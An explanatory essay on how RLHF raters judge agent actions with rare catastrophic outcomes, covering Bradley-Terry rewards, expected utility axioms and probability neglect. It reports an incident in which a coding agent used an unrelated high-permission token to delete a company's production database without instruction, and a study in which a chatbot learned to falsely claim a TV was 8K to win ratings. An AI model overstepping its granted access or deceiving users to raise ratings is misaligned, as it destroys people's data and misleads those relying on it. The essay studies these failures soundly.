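# Human feedback on actions with rare catastrophic outcomes

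## How human comparisons become reward, and an example of rare harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what the systems do. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write down a formula for it. A person, called a rater, says which of two answers or actions is better. Many such comparisons together determine which behaviour the training rewards.

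The method was used early on for simulated control problems and chatbot text, where a rater can see much of what matters from the result. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, are harder to rate. Two ways of doing a task may look equally competent and nearly always end equally well, even though one has a tiny chance of destroying something valuable. Which is better depends on how likely and how severe that damage is, and a rater can't see either by watching the agent work.

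### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect human comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each response or action a single number. Finally, they generate many responses with the language model, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Raters take no part in this last step, so their judgments affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

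To get from "B is better" to a number, developers need an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on training simulators from preferences, gives it for two stretches of an agent's behaviour. With A and B for the two actions, it reads:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

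P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the reward model gives to the two actions, and exp is the exponential function, which turns any reward into a positive number. The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either action. The rater picks A about 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% of the time if it is higher by 2.

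Training uses this formula in reverse, adjusting the rewards to make each recorded answer (1 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for a tie) more probable. If 80 of 100 raters prefer B, the rewards that fit best put B ahead by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only differences between rewards matter, since adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged. A single comparison shows which action a rater prefers but not by how much. Training infers the strength of the preference from how often raters agree and how each action fares against others. So if raters agree because they all make the same mistake, the fitted gap will be large and wrong.

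RLHF is now one part of how developers train a language model after its initial training. Lambert describes it alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Neither development solves the problem of rare harm. A test that checks only whether an agent changed a database correctly gives the same result whether or not the agent made a copy first.

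### Risky actions as lotteries

An action with an uncertain result is a lottery in the sense that decision theorists give the word: a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, apply the idea to a robot moving among pedestrians, where the same movement may end in a clear passage or, rarely, in a collision. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula and put the value V of the whole lottery where the reward stood:

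P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(V(A) − V(B)))]

The number β measures how closely the rater's answers follow the values. When β is near zero, the rater chooses almost at random, and when β is large, the rater almost always picks the action with the higher value.

In the textbook account, a rater arrives at V by calculating expected utility. The rater gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. For an action with outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on, which have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, V = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …. Tung and colleagues point out that most methods of learning rewards from comparisons assume that people do something like this.

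The influence that a stated probability has on a person's choice, called its decision weight, can differ from the probability itself. One formula for the weight of a probability p is exp(−(−ln p)^γ), where γ = 1 returns p unchanged and lower values of γ inflate small probabilities. Tung and colleagues gave their most risk-sensitive simulated raters a γ of 0.5. At that setting, a chance of 1 in 10,000 gets a weight of about 4.8%, and a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 gets about 2.4%. Both weights are calculated from an assumed curve, and nobody measured them in people.

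### A change to a live database

Suppose an agent must change a company's live database, the one its customers are using. Action A changes the database directly. Action B makes a copy first and takes 5 minutes longer. The chance of destroying the data is 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 1,000,000 for B. Rebuilding the data would take 200,000 minutes of work, roughly 83 forty-hour weeks for one person. Utility here is measured in minutes, which assumes that losing twice as many minutes is twice as bad.

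| | Action A: change directly | Action B: copy first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra time | 0 min | 5 min |
| Chance of destroying the data | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss, data worth 200,000 min | 20 min | 0.2 min |
| Total expected cost | 20 min | 5.2 min |
| Expected loss, data worth 20,000 min | 2 min | 0.02 min |
| Total expected cost | 2 min | 5.02 min |

With data worth 200,000 minutes, B is better by 14.8 minutes. With data worth 20,000 minutes, A is better by 3.02 minutes, because the copy now costs more time than it saves on average. The answer flips at a loss of about 50,500 minutes. It flips with the probability as well: leave the loss at 200,000 minutes, lower A's chance of disaster to 1 in 100,000, and A costs 2 minutes against B's 5.2. (For any given loss and delay there is a threshold probability, the chance of harm at which the precaution just becomes worth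 its cost.)

The right label for the pair therefore depends on probability times severity, and a rater who can judge only one of the two well cannot reliably give it. "Always make a copy" is not a safe default for the label either, at least if the aim is an agent that takes precautions only when they are worth the time. A rater with the inflated weights above would choose B in both versions of the example, although B is right in only one. At a loss of 20,000 minutes, A would feel like losing about 960 minutes and B like losing about 490, so the 5 minutes would barely affect the choice.

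### A deletion in April 2026

The bad outcome in the example has happened. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how it happened. The agent was working on a task in the staging system, which companies keep for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file. The token had far wider permissions than the task needed, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database.

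In *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) reported that an agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's database and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. The hosting provider, Railway, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), which describes the deletion as a step the agent took toward fixing something unrelated. Railway's dashboard gave human users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used carried it out at once. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to that interface. The founder of PocketOS and Railway each had a reputation to protect, but they agree that the agent deleted live data without being told to and that the command took effect immediately.

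The case also bears on action B. PocketOS had backups, and the same command put them out of the company's reach. The data came back from backups that Railway held itself. A copy lowers the risk a hundredfold, as the example assumes, only if the mistake that destroys the data does not take the copy with it. That is not a given. Kaya and colleagues ran small open-weight models on database tasks with built-in hazards, and in 215 of the 392 trials that ended in permanent loss, the only thing lost was a backup table stored beside the original. (The wording of one task invited this, since it told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left the backup out.)

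Neither a single case nor a large collection of cases shows how often agents destroy live data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events, including 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. But Kumar and colleagues stress that nobody can calculate a failure rate from the registry, because it doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are therefore assumptions, and they would be hard to replace with measurements. To show with 95% confidence that an action fails less than once in a million runs, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

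### One user and a million runs

If the chance of disaster under action A is 1 in 10,000, a single user who asks for such a change once a week would wait about 190 years, on average, for the first one. If that user prefers the faster agent, years of experience will probably seem to confirm the choice.

The developer is in a different position, because training gives every copy of the agent the same habit. Over a million runs, action A destroys about 100 databases and action B about one. The time lost is 20 million minutes with A and 5.2 million with B, of which 5 million are spent making copies. A is already worse by 14.8 minutes in a single run, so the number of runs does not change which action is better. But a loss that is a remote possibility for one user becomes, for the developer, a nearly certain number of ruined databases that somebody will have to answer for. A rater who prefers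 action A because they expect it to go fine has given the wrong label, even though it does go fine 9,999 times in 10,000.

### Judging before or after the outcome

The timing of the rater's judgment also matters. Raters give foresight feedback before an action's outcome is known, so they have to predict what will follow, and they give hindsight feedback after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two on chatbots that advise shoppers, using a language model as both the customer and the rater. Under foresight feedback, ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned, for instance, to claim that a television had 8K resolution when it did not. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, ratings and real value rose together. A further study with human participants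 also favoured hindsight feedback.

That is good evidence for using hindsight when bad advice usually shows in the result. A shopper who wanted 8K and bought something else almost always finds out. In the database example, a rater who sees one real outcome of action A will almost always see an intact database and five minutes saved, and will have good reason to prefer A. A simulation that draws outcomes at their true rates has the same problem. When harm is this rare, someone has to judge how likely it is, and in an ordinary comparison the rater has to do it.

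A rater may get the comparison wrong in at least three ways. People may respond to how bad a loss is while largely ignoring how likely it is (probability neglect). They may respond in nearly the same way to a chance of 1 in 10,000 and a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 (probability insensitivity). Or their judgments may lie closer together than the quantities they judge, especially near the ends of a scale (compression). The Bradley-Terry model turns their answers, right or wrong, into rewards, and training then increases the reward the agent receives. Can people's comparisons convey the probability of a rare harm multiplied by its severity, which the right label requires?

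## What consistent comparisons of risky actions would reveal

A perfect rater would know the chance of every outcome, have settled views about how bad each one is, and answer the same question the same way every time. Comparisons from this rater could convey probability times severity, but only if the developer asked about the right pairs.

### Why an order of outcomes is not enough

If the results of the database change were certain, the rater would prefer finishing at once to finishing five minutes late, and finishing five minutes late to losing the data. These preferences would be the same whether rebuilding the data took 200,000 minutes, 20,000 minutes or six. A developer could collect millions of these comparisons and still not know whether a five-minute copy is worth making.

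Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They asked which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of a given kind. Error-free comparisons of finished runs give only the order of the runs, which is not enough to find the best behaviour when actions have uncertain results. Comparisons of lotteries over runs determine the reward function except for its unit of measurement, the rewards of events that can't happen, and some shifting of reward between earlier and later steps. None of these changes the best behaviour in the same environment.

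For language models, Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no training method that relies on comparing responses to the same prompt can always find the model its developer would most prefer. For example, one model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style of its answers on two. The second model wins more comparisons, but the developer may prefer the first. Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking raters how much they would pay for each improvement, and they had five people do this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on these prices predicted unseen prices with 56% less squared error than a model trained on wins alone. This shows that the prices were not just noise, but the model trained on prices had the advantage of being tested on the kind of answer it was trained on.

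One could also rank the comparisons by how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this using the time raters take to answer. Under certain assumptions, a complete ranking of the gaps between outcomes determines the utilities, apart from their zero and unit. Knowing that one gap is larger than another doesn't show that it is 40,000 times larger, so for a rare catastrophe this method would need many intermediate losses, whereas a lottery can show the ratio directly.

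### How a lottery measures a loss

Offer the rater a choice between a certain delay of five minutes and a gamble. With probability p the gamble destroys the data, and otherwise the work finishes at once. If p is 1 in 10, the rater waits. If p is 1 in a billion, the rater takes the gamble. Somewhere in between is a probability at which the rater doesn't mind either way, and there the two options must be equally bad:

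5 = p × L, so L = 5/p

If a rater is indifferent between a five-minute delay and a 1 in 40,000 chance (p = 0.000025) of losing the data, then L, the loss in minutes, is 200,000. The rater therefore considers losing the data 40,000 times as bad as the delay. Minutes are only a convenient unit, and any scale with that ratio would do.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works for any set of outcomes if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain them roughly as follows:

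- **Completeness:** the person can rank any two lotteries, or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** if a coin toss decides whether the person gets the chosen lottery or some third one, the possibility of the third one doesn't change the choice.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

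A person whose preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added a fifth axiom, about how putting one more event at the start of a sequence changes its value. They proved that a single reward number for each step can represent a person's preferences exactly when all five axioms hold. Anyone who trains an agent on a single reward therefore assumes that the preferences it represents satisfy these axioms.

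### Learning the threshold from decisions

Often a developer has only a record of what people decided. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how much such a record reveals. Their main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. From the symptoms and tests, the doctor arrives at a probability q that the patient is having one. There are four possible costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, but only one number made from them affects what the doctor should do:

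c = (C₁₀ − C₀₀) / (C₁₀ + C₀₁ − C₀₀ − C₁₁)

The first subscript is the decision (1 for treating) and the second is the truth (1 for a heart attack). The best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c, so c is the threshold probability. In the database example, the decision is whether to make a copy and the truth is whether a direct change would destroy the data. A copy costs 5 minutes either way, a direct change that goes well costs nothing, and a direct change that goes badly costs 200,000. The formula gives 5/200,000, or 0.000025, the same break-even point as before. (This assumes a copy that never fails. If the chance of losing the data even with a copy is 1 in 1,000,000, the threshold becomes 0.000026.)

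An observer who knows q for each case can estimate c by finding where the decisions switch, but not if every case is clear-cut. A doctor who always knows the truth treats every heart attack and nobody else, whatever the value of c, and Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can then learn c, however many decisions it observes. They also give the example of quarantine, where nobody would confine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, but decisions about a traveller with some symptoms and no test show how people weigh public health against freedom of movement.

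How many decisions does the observer need? Suppose the aim is to find c to within ε. The estimate can be further off than that only if no case falls in the stretch of width ε just below c, or none falls in the stretch just above it. Let d be the density of cases around the threshold. Each case lands in a given stretch with probability of at least dε, so the chance that m cases all miss it is at most exp(−mdε). Allowing for both stretches, the observer can keep the risk of failure below δ with

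m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions. Laidlaw and Russell proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Learning a threshold of 0.000025 to within half its value requires an ε of 0.0000125. If the cases are spread evenly over probabilities from 0 to 1, d is 1 and 1/(dε) is 80,000. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in 10,000, d is 10,000 and 1/(dε) is 8. Multiplying by ln(2/δ), which is about 3.7 for 95% confidence, gives full counts of roughly 295,000 and 30 cases. The counts differ only because almost none of the cases spread from 0 to 1 are close enough to the threshold to be useful.

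A developer who can choose the questions needs even fewer in the worst case. If each question asks about the middle of the remaining range, 16 error-free answers narrow the range from 0 to 1 to a width of less than 0.000025. But Laidlaw and Russell prefer to observe decisions where possible, because people may treat chances they have only read about differently from chances they have experienced.

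Laidlaw and Russell also allow for some systematic errors. For example, a doctor may look only at blood pressure and heart rate, and make the best decisions those two measurements permit. If the observer knows what the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed is the same as before. If the observer doesn't know, the number that guarantees success grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the guarantee needs further conditions. Leaving out the other factors, 1/(dε²) is 6.4 billion for evenly spread cases and 640,000 for cases below 1 in 10,000. A better method might need fewer decisions, but a rare-harm threshold is very small, so ε must be small too, and squaring it greatly increases the number. Laidlaw and Russell assume throughout that people minimise expected loss, and they leave alternatives such as distorted decision weights to later work.

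### Separating values from beliefs

So far the observer and the rater have agreed about the probabilities. If they disagree, the break-even point is misleading, because it reveals only the product of the loss and the probability the rater assigns to it. Suppose a rater is indifferent between a five-minute delay and a gamble whose true chance of disaster is 0.000025, but believes the chance is ten times higher. The rater must be treating the disaster as a loss of 20,000 minutes, but an observer who uses the true chance will infer 200,000. If the rater overstates every small chance tenfold, more comparisons of the same kind won't expose the error.

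Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study this problem for raters who see only the first part of what an agent does. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A rater who wrongly believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will want it to go left. A method that assumes the rater's beliefs are correct then learns that something on the left is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each partial run by the reward so far plus the rater's own estimate of the reward to follow. They prove that, under two axioms, this recovers the right reward even when the estimate is wrong.

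That's an advance, but it can separate values from beliefs only for events that occur in the runs. If the data survives in every run the raters see, its loss affects their answers only through their expectations, and the reward for losing it remains unknown. Telling the raters the probability of loss would help if they believe it and can use it.

### When raters slip

Real raters sometimes answer the same comparison differently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, how often they do this reveals the size of the gap between two rewards. Skalse and colleagues found that these noisy comparisons contain more information than error-free ones, but they add that this depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

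Choice frequencies are also a poor measure of very large reward gaps. At a reward difference of 10, about 1 answer in 22,000 favors the worse option, and at a difference of 20 it is about 1 in 485 million. Whitfill and Slocum compare a response that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so the model gives the two improvements equal weight. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any given pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

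Detecting a small difference in reward takes many labels. If two actions differ by 0.01 in reward, raters choose the better one 50.25% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% with 95% confidence takes about (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0025)², or roughly 150,000 labels. With that many, the developer still has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance takes about 314,000.

A gap of 0.01 is quite plausible for the database example. The expected losses of the two actions differ by 14.8 minutes, which is a gap of 0.01 for a rater who picks the better action 73% of the time when the difference is 1,480 minutes (about a day). Finding the threshold to within half its value is harder still, because at half the threshold probability the gamble is better than the delay by only 2.5 minutes. With this rater, a comparison at that probability would need more than five million labels.

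About 30 decisions were enough earlier only because the rater never made a mistake. The figure of five million may be too pessimistic, since a reward model can pool answers to similar questions. People's mistakes may also depend more on the ratio of two harms than on the difference between them. If so, the Bradley-Terry model misdescribes the noise, and the developer would need to know its correct form to infer the sizes of the harms from it.

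### Does every catastrophe have a break-even chance?

The lottery method also depends on continuity. Few people would dispute continuity for modest losses, but some economists and philosophers doubt that it holds for catastrophes.

Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, argues that expected utility is insensitive to low-probability events. She assumes that utilities have an upper and a lower limit, as economists often do to avoid gambles of infinite value. Suppose all utilities lie between −K and K, and lottery x has an expected utility δ higher than lottery y. She proves that changing the outcomes of both lotteries in states with a total probability below δ/(6K) cannot reverse their ranking, whatever the new outcomes are within those limits. In later work, she also argues that "monotone continuity", an assumption used by Villegas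 and Arrow, neglects rare events.

The proof is sound, but "insensitive" seems the wrong word for the result, which establishes only that a clear preference survives a small enough change. The cut-off depends on the two lotteries, so it isn't a fixed probability below which harm stops counting. For the two database actions, δ is 14.8 and K is about 200,000, so the cut-off is about 1 in 81,000. The 1 in 10,000 risk of a direct change is well above that, which is why the copy wins. For two actions closer in value, the cut-off is lower.

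Chichilnisky's axioms lead to a rule that adds a term for catastrophes to expected utility. In her example with a numbered list of states, the added term depends only on where the outcomes tend as the list goes on for ever, so changing the outcome in one state, or in a million, doesn't affect it. The term would therefore give no extra weight to a single database loss with a chance of 1 in 10,000. She also describes an electricity company that maximises its expected output while minimising the chance of a blackout. But if the company applies a penalty proportional to that chance, it is still maximising expected utility, with a lower utility assigned to blackouts.

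Wolfgang Buchholz and Michael Schymura (2012), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Tyranny of Catastrophic Risks*, worry about the opposite result. If people are averse enough to risk, and utility has no lower limit, a catastrophe can dominate a decision even when its probability is negligible. For example, if the utility of an income c is −1/c, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending up with a millionth of one's income is about as bad as losing half of it for certain. With weaker aversion to risk, the catastrophe stops mattering as its probability approaches zero, which Buchholz and Schymura also find unacceptable.

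These results are more about the choice of utilities than about continuity. Expected utility can give a catastrophe any finite weight. A rater who thinks losing the data is far worse than 200,000 minutes of work, perhaps because the company's customers would be stranded, can express that by giving the loss a larger weight, without changing the axioms.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers think it is reasonable to treat very small chances as if they were zero. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that no practical activity requires unlimited precision, so a rational person may ignore outcomes whose probability is low enough. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends a similar view. The view is attractive because of gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, where maximizing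 expected utility can require giving up almost anything for that chance.

The view is harder to apply in ordinary cases. A rater whose cut-off is 1 in 1,000 ignores the danger of a direct change and never asks for a copy, so over a million runs the agent destroys about 100 databases. The rater could apply the cut-off to all the runs together, but would need a reason to group them that way. The result also depends on what counts as one outcome. A 1 in 500 chance of losing the data today is above the cut-off, but if each hour is counted separately, it becomes 24 chances of about 1 in 12,000, all below the cut-off.

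Petra Kosonen, in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities violate independence and continuity, and that others can exploit them as a result. The same rater can illustrate the violation of independence. Suppose a more dangerous job has a 1 in 20 chance of coming up and, if it does, a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the data unless there is a copy. The rater plans to make one. Before the rater knows whether the job will come up, the chance of disaster without a copy is 1 in 2,000. The rater ignores a chance that small, and so will give up a few seconds to change the plan and skip the copy. If the job does come up, the chance rises to 1 in 100, which the rater takes seriously, giving up a few more seconds to return to the original plan. Either way, the rater ends up worse off than if the plan had never changed. Someone who foresees this can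 refuse the first switch, but Kosonen considers several such escapes and concludes that the problem still counts against discounting.

But rejecting discounting also has a drawback, as *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows. Making a guaranteed benefit vastly larger but slightly less likely looks like an improvement. Repeating this step enough times turns the guaranteed benefit into a minute chance of something enormous. Anyone who accepts every step must either prefer that final gamble to the guaranteed benefit or give up transitivity. Discounting small probabilities means rejecting some step, and therefore holding that no increase in the benefit, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability.

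All three positions are uncomfortable, but the paradox arises only when stakes can grow without limit, and a database has a limited value. A rater who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing it gives up 20 minutes on average to save five, which has little to do with avoiding absurd gambles.

### Refusing any chance of ruin

The opposite attitude is to refuse every avoidable chance of disaster, however small. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this as an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with some chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any lottery with none. A rater who follows it has no break-even point, since no probability of disaster is low enough to be worth five minutes, and so violates continuity. The other three axioms can still hold. If they do, a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954 shows that the rater's preferences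 fit a list of utilities in order of priority. Two are enough here, the probability of avoiding ruin and then, when that is equal, the expected utility of everything else.

The refusal is coherent, but no single reward can represent it for all lotteries. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences (2022)* describes a way to fit a ranked list of rewards to people's comparisons. The second reward matters only when two actions have exactly the same chance of disaster, which real actions almost never do. The rater must therefore prefer a copy that takes a year to one that takes five minutes if the slower copy is safer by 1 in a billion. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only goals that people will not trade against each other, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

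A more common rule is a cap, which forbids actions above some level of risk and selects the fastest of the rest. Bowling and colleagues point out that such constraints can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the cap is 1 in 20,000. The rule forbids a direct change, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, and requires a copy. If a coin toss decides whether the job is necessary at all, the direct change's overall chance of disaster falls to 1 in 20,000. The rule then allows the direct change and selects it because it is faster, even though it is just as dangerous as before if the job has to be done. An organisation may still want a cap because it is easy to check, but that doesn't show that the harm itself becomes worse at 1 in 20,000.

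### Values and inconsistencies

When raters disagree with the expected costs, a developer needs to know which answers to correct. Some of these answers are consistent. For example, a rater who values the data at two million minutes will ask for a copy at any risk above 1 in 400,000. The developer may think two million minutes is too high, but it is a judgment about severity, which is what the developer wanted to learn about.

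A rater who consistently refuses any risk of ruin could also be expressing a value. A developer can test for consistency by asking whether the rater would wait a week to cut the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 2,000,000. A rater who would not wait accepts some risk to save time, and so has a break-even point. The test matters because fear can also make a rater refuse at first. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery and found that some participants focused on it excessively.

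Violations of independence are harder to classify. Chichilnisky discusses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which at least 65% of participants made the same two choices. They preferred a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also preferred a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utilities for these amounts fit both choices. But missing out on a certain $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing in a gamble. If that regret is part of the outcome, the choices can be consistent. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* raises the same doubt about goals that no reward can express, since either some reasonable goals violate the axioms or those goals are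 not reasonable.

Other answers can't be defended this way. A rater shouldn't change their mind when the same chance appears as 0.01% instead of 1 in 10,000, or choose the riskier of two actions that are otherwise identical. An answer based on a false belief about the probability doesn't reflect the rater's values either. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish a person's goals from the person's often irrational behaviour in pursuing them.

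A rater who barely distinguishes one small chance from another can also give contradictory answers. Suppose the rater will wait five minutes to reduce the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, and then another five to remove it, but refuses to wait ten minutes to go straight from 1 in 10,000 to zero. These three answers form a cycle, so neither a single reward nor a ranked list of rewards can reproduce them.

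## Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a possible outcome stirs strong emotions, people focus on the outcome and pay too little attention to how likely it is. For example, people who are offered a precaution against a threat may decide whether to take it based mainly on how frightening the threat is. Sunstein accepts that large differences in probability still affect what people do, but far less than expected utility theory requires.

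A rater who overweights small chances, unlike one who neglects probability, still gives a larger chance more weight than a smaller one. With the inflated decision weights calculated earlier (4.8% for a chance of 1 in 10,000 and 2.4% for 1 in 1,000,000), changing the database directly seems twice as dangerous as copying it first. A rater who ignores probability completely sees the two actions as equally dangerous, because both can destroy the data.

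Probability neglect also differs from misjudging a probability. Someone who has just read about a deleted database may overestimate how often deletions happen but still weigh that estimate sensibly. In Sunstein's account of probability neglect, a vivid image makes people stop caring how often the outcome occurs. He concedes that the two are often hard to tell apart.

### Paying to avoid a shock

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Some participants read that the chance was 1%, others that it was 99%. Other groups considered the same chances of a $20 penalty. Sunstein gives the median answers:

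| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance rose 99-fold between the columns. Payments to avoid the penalty rose 18-fold, but payments to avoid the shock rose by only 43%. People overweighted the small chance even for money, offering $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, which is an expected loss of 20 cents. They overweighted it far more for the shock. If avoiding a 99% chance of the shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered $7.

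The payments were hypothetical, and a later study did not support another of the paper's predictions. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated a test of whether emotionally attractive options gain appeal when they are uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an online record of replications, lists a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08; researchers usually call 0.2 small). That test concerned attractive outcomes, so it doesn't contradict the finding about payments to avoid shocks, but it is a reason not to rely on the original paper alone.

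### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein's own experiment used probabilities much closer to those in the database example. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. Some read a plain description, while others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. The average payments were:

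| Description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | $71.25 | $194.44 | 173% |
| Vivid | $132.95 | $241.30 | 81% |

A tenfold increase in the risk should raise the payment about tenfold. The payment less than tripled with the plain description and less than doubled with the vivid one. The difference between the two descriptions was in the direction Sunstein predicted, but it wasn't statistically significant. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports a repeat at Harvard that fits the prediction better. The average payment there rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description and only from $211 to $250 with the vivid one, but at least one of the groups had just 13 students.

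The answer sheet probably made the students look less sensitive to probability than they were. They had to tick $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400 or "$800 or more", so a student who thought the smaller risk was worth $5 had to choose between $0 and $25.

Even so, payments like these would mislead a developer who used the lottery method and divided each payment by the probability. With the vivid description, the calculated loss from a case of cancer is $133 million when the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 and $24 million when it is 1 in 100,000, although the disease is the same.

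### Distorted weights or no weights

Sunstein interprets the shock result as neglect, but Rottenstreich and Hsee explain it as overweighting. In their view, people do weigh the probability of an emotional outcome, but on a more distorted curve than for less emotional ones. The weight jumps when the outcome becomes possible, changes little over the middle of the range, and jumps again when the outcome becomes certain. If raters do this, a developer might measure the curve and correct for it in training, whereas if they ignore probabilities, their answers contain no information about them to recover.

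Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, looked for the difference in choices between medicines. Students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as insomnia or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause these side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount they had said they would pay to avoid it.

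Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, and the other has a 10% chance of causing insomnia. A student who compares expected losses will choose the second drug, because its expected loss is 2.5 francs and the first drug's is 3. But a student who compares only the worst outcome of each drug will choose the first, because fever is less bad than insomnia. Decision theorists call this second rule minimax, and it does not use probabilities.

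In a study of 40 students, minimax best described the choices of 45% when they chose between drugs, but only 5% when they chose between sums of money. In another study, of 96 students, the figures were 76% and 21%. The second study also hid the probabilities and outcomes behind on-screen boxes that students had to click to open. For money, they opened probabilities and outcomes about equally often. For side effects, they opened probabilities 4.0 times per choice and outcomes 4.5 times. The students who fitted minimax still opened the probabilities more than four times per choice on average, so they evidently saw the probabilities but didn't use them.

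These figures compare minimax with a model that multiplies outcomes by their exact probabilities. When Pachur and colleagues let the model use distorted probability weights instead, it fitted the choices between drugs about as well as minimax did. In both studies, the best-fitting curve for side effects was so flat that nearly every chance short of certainty had the same weight (about 84% in the larger study), which amounts to probability neglect.

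Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, gave 82 students 44 choices of each kind, enough to fit a separate curve to each person. Among the half who saw the side effects without prices, distorted weighting best described 95% of students when the outcomes were sums of money, but only 29% when they were side effects. For side effects, minimax best described 31%, and neither rule described the remaining 40%. Emotional outcomes therefore don't seem to affect everyone in the same way, so a developer who corrected all raters with a single curve would be wrong about many of them.

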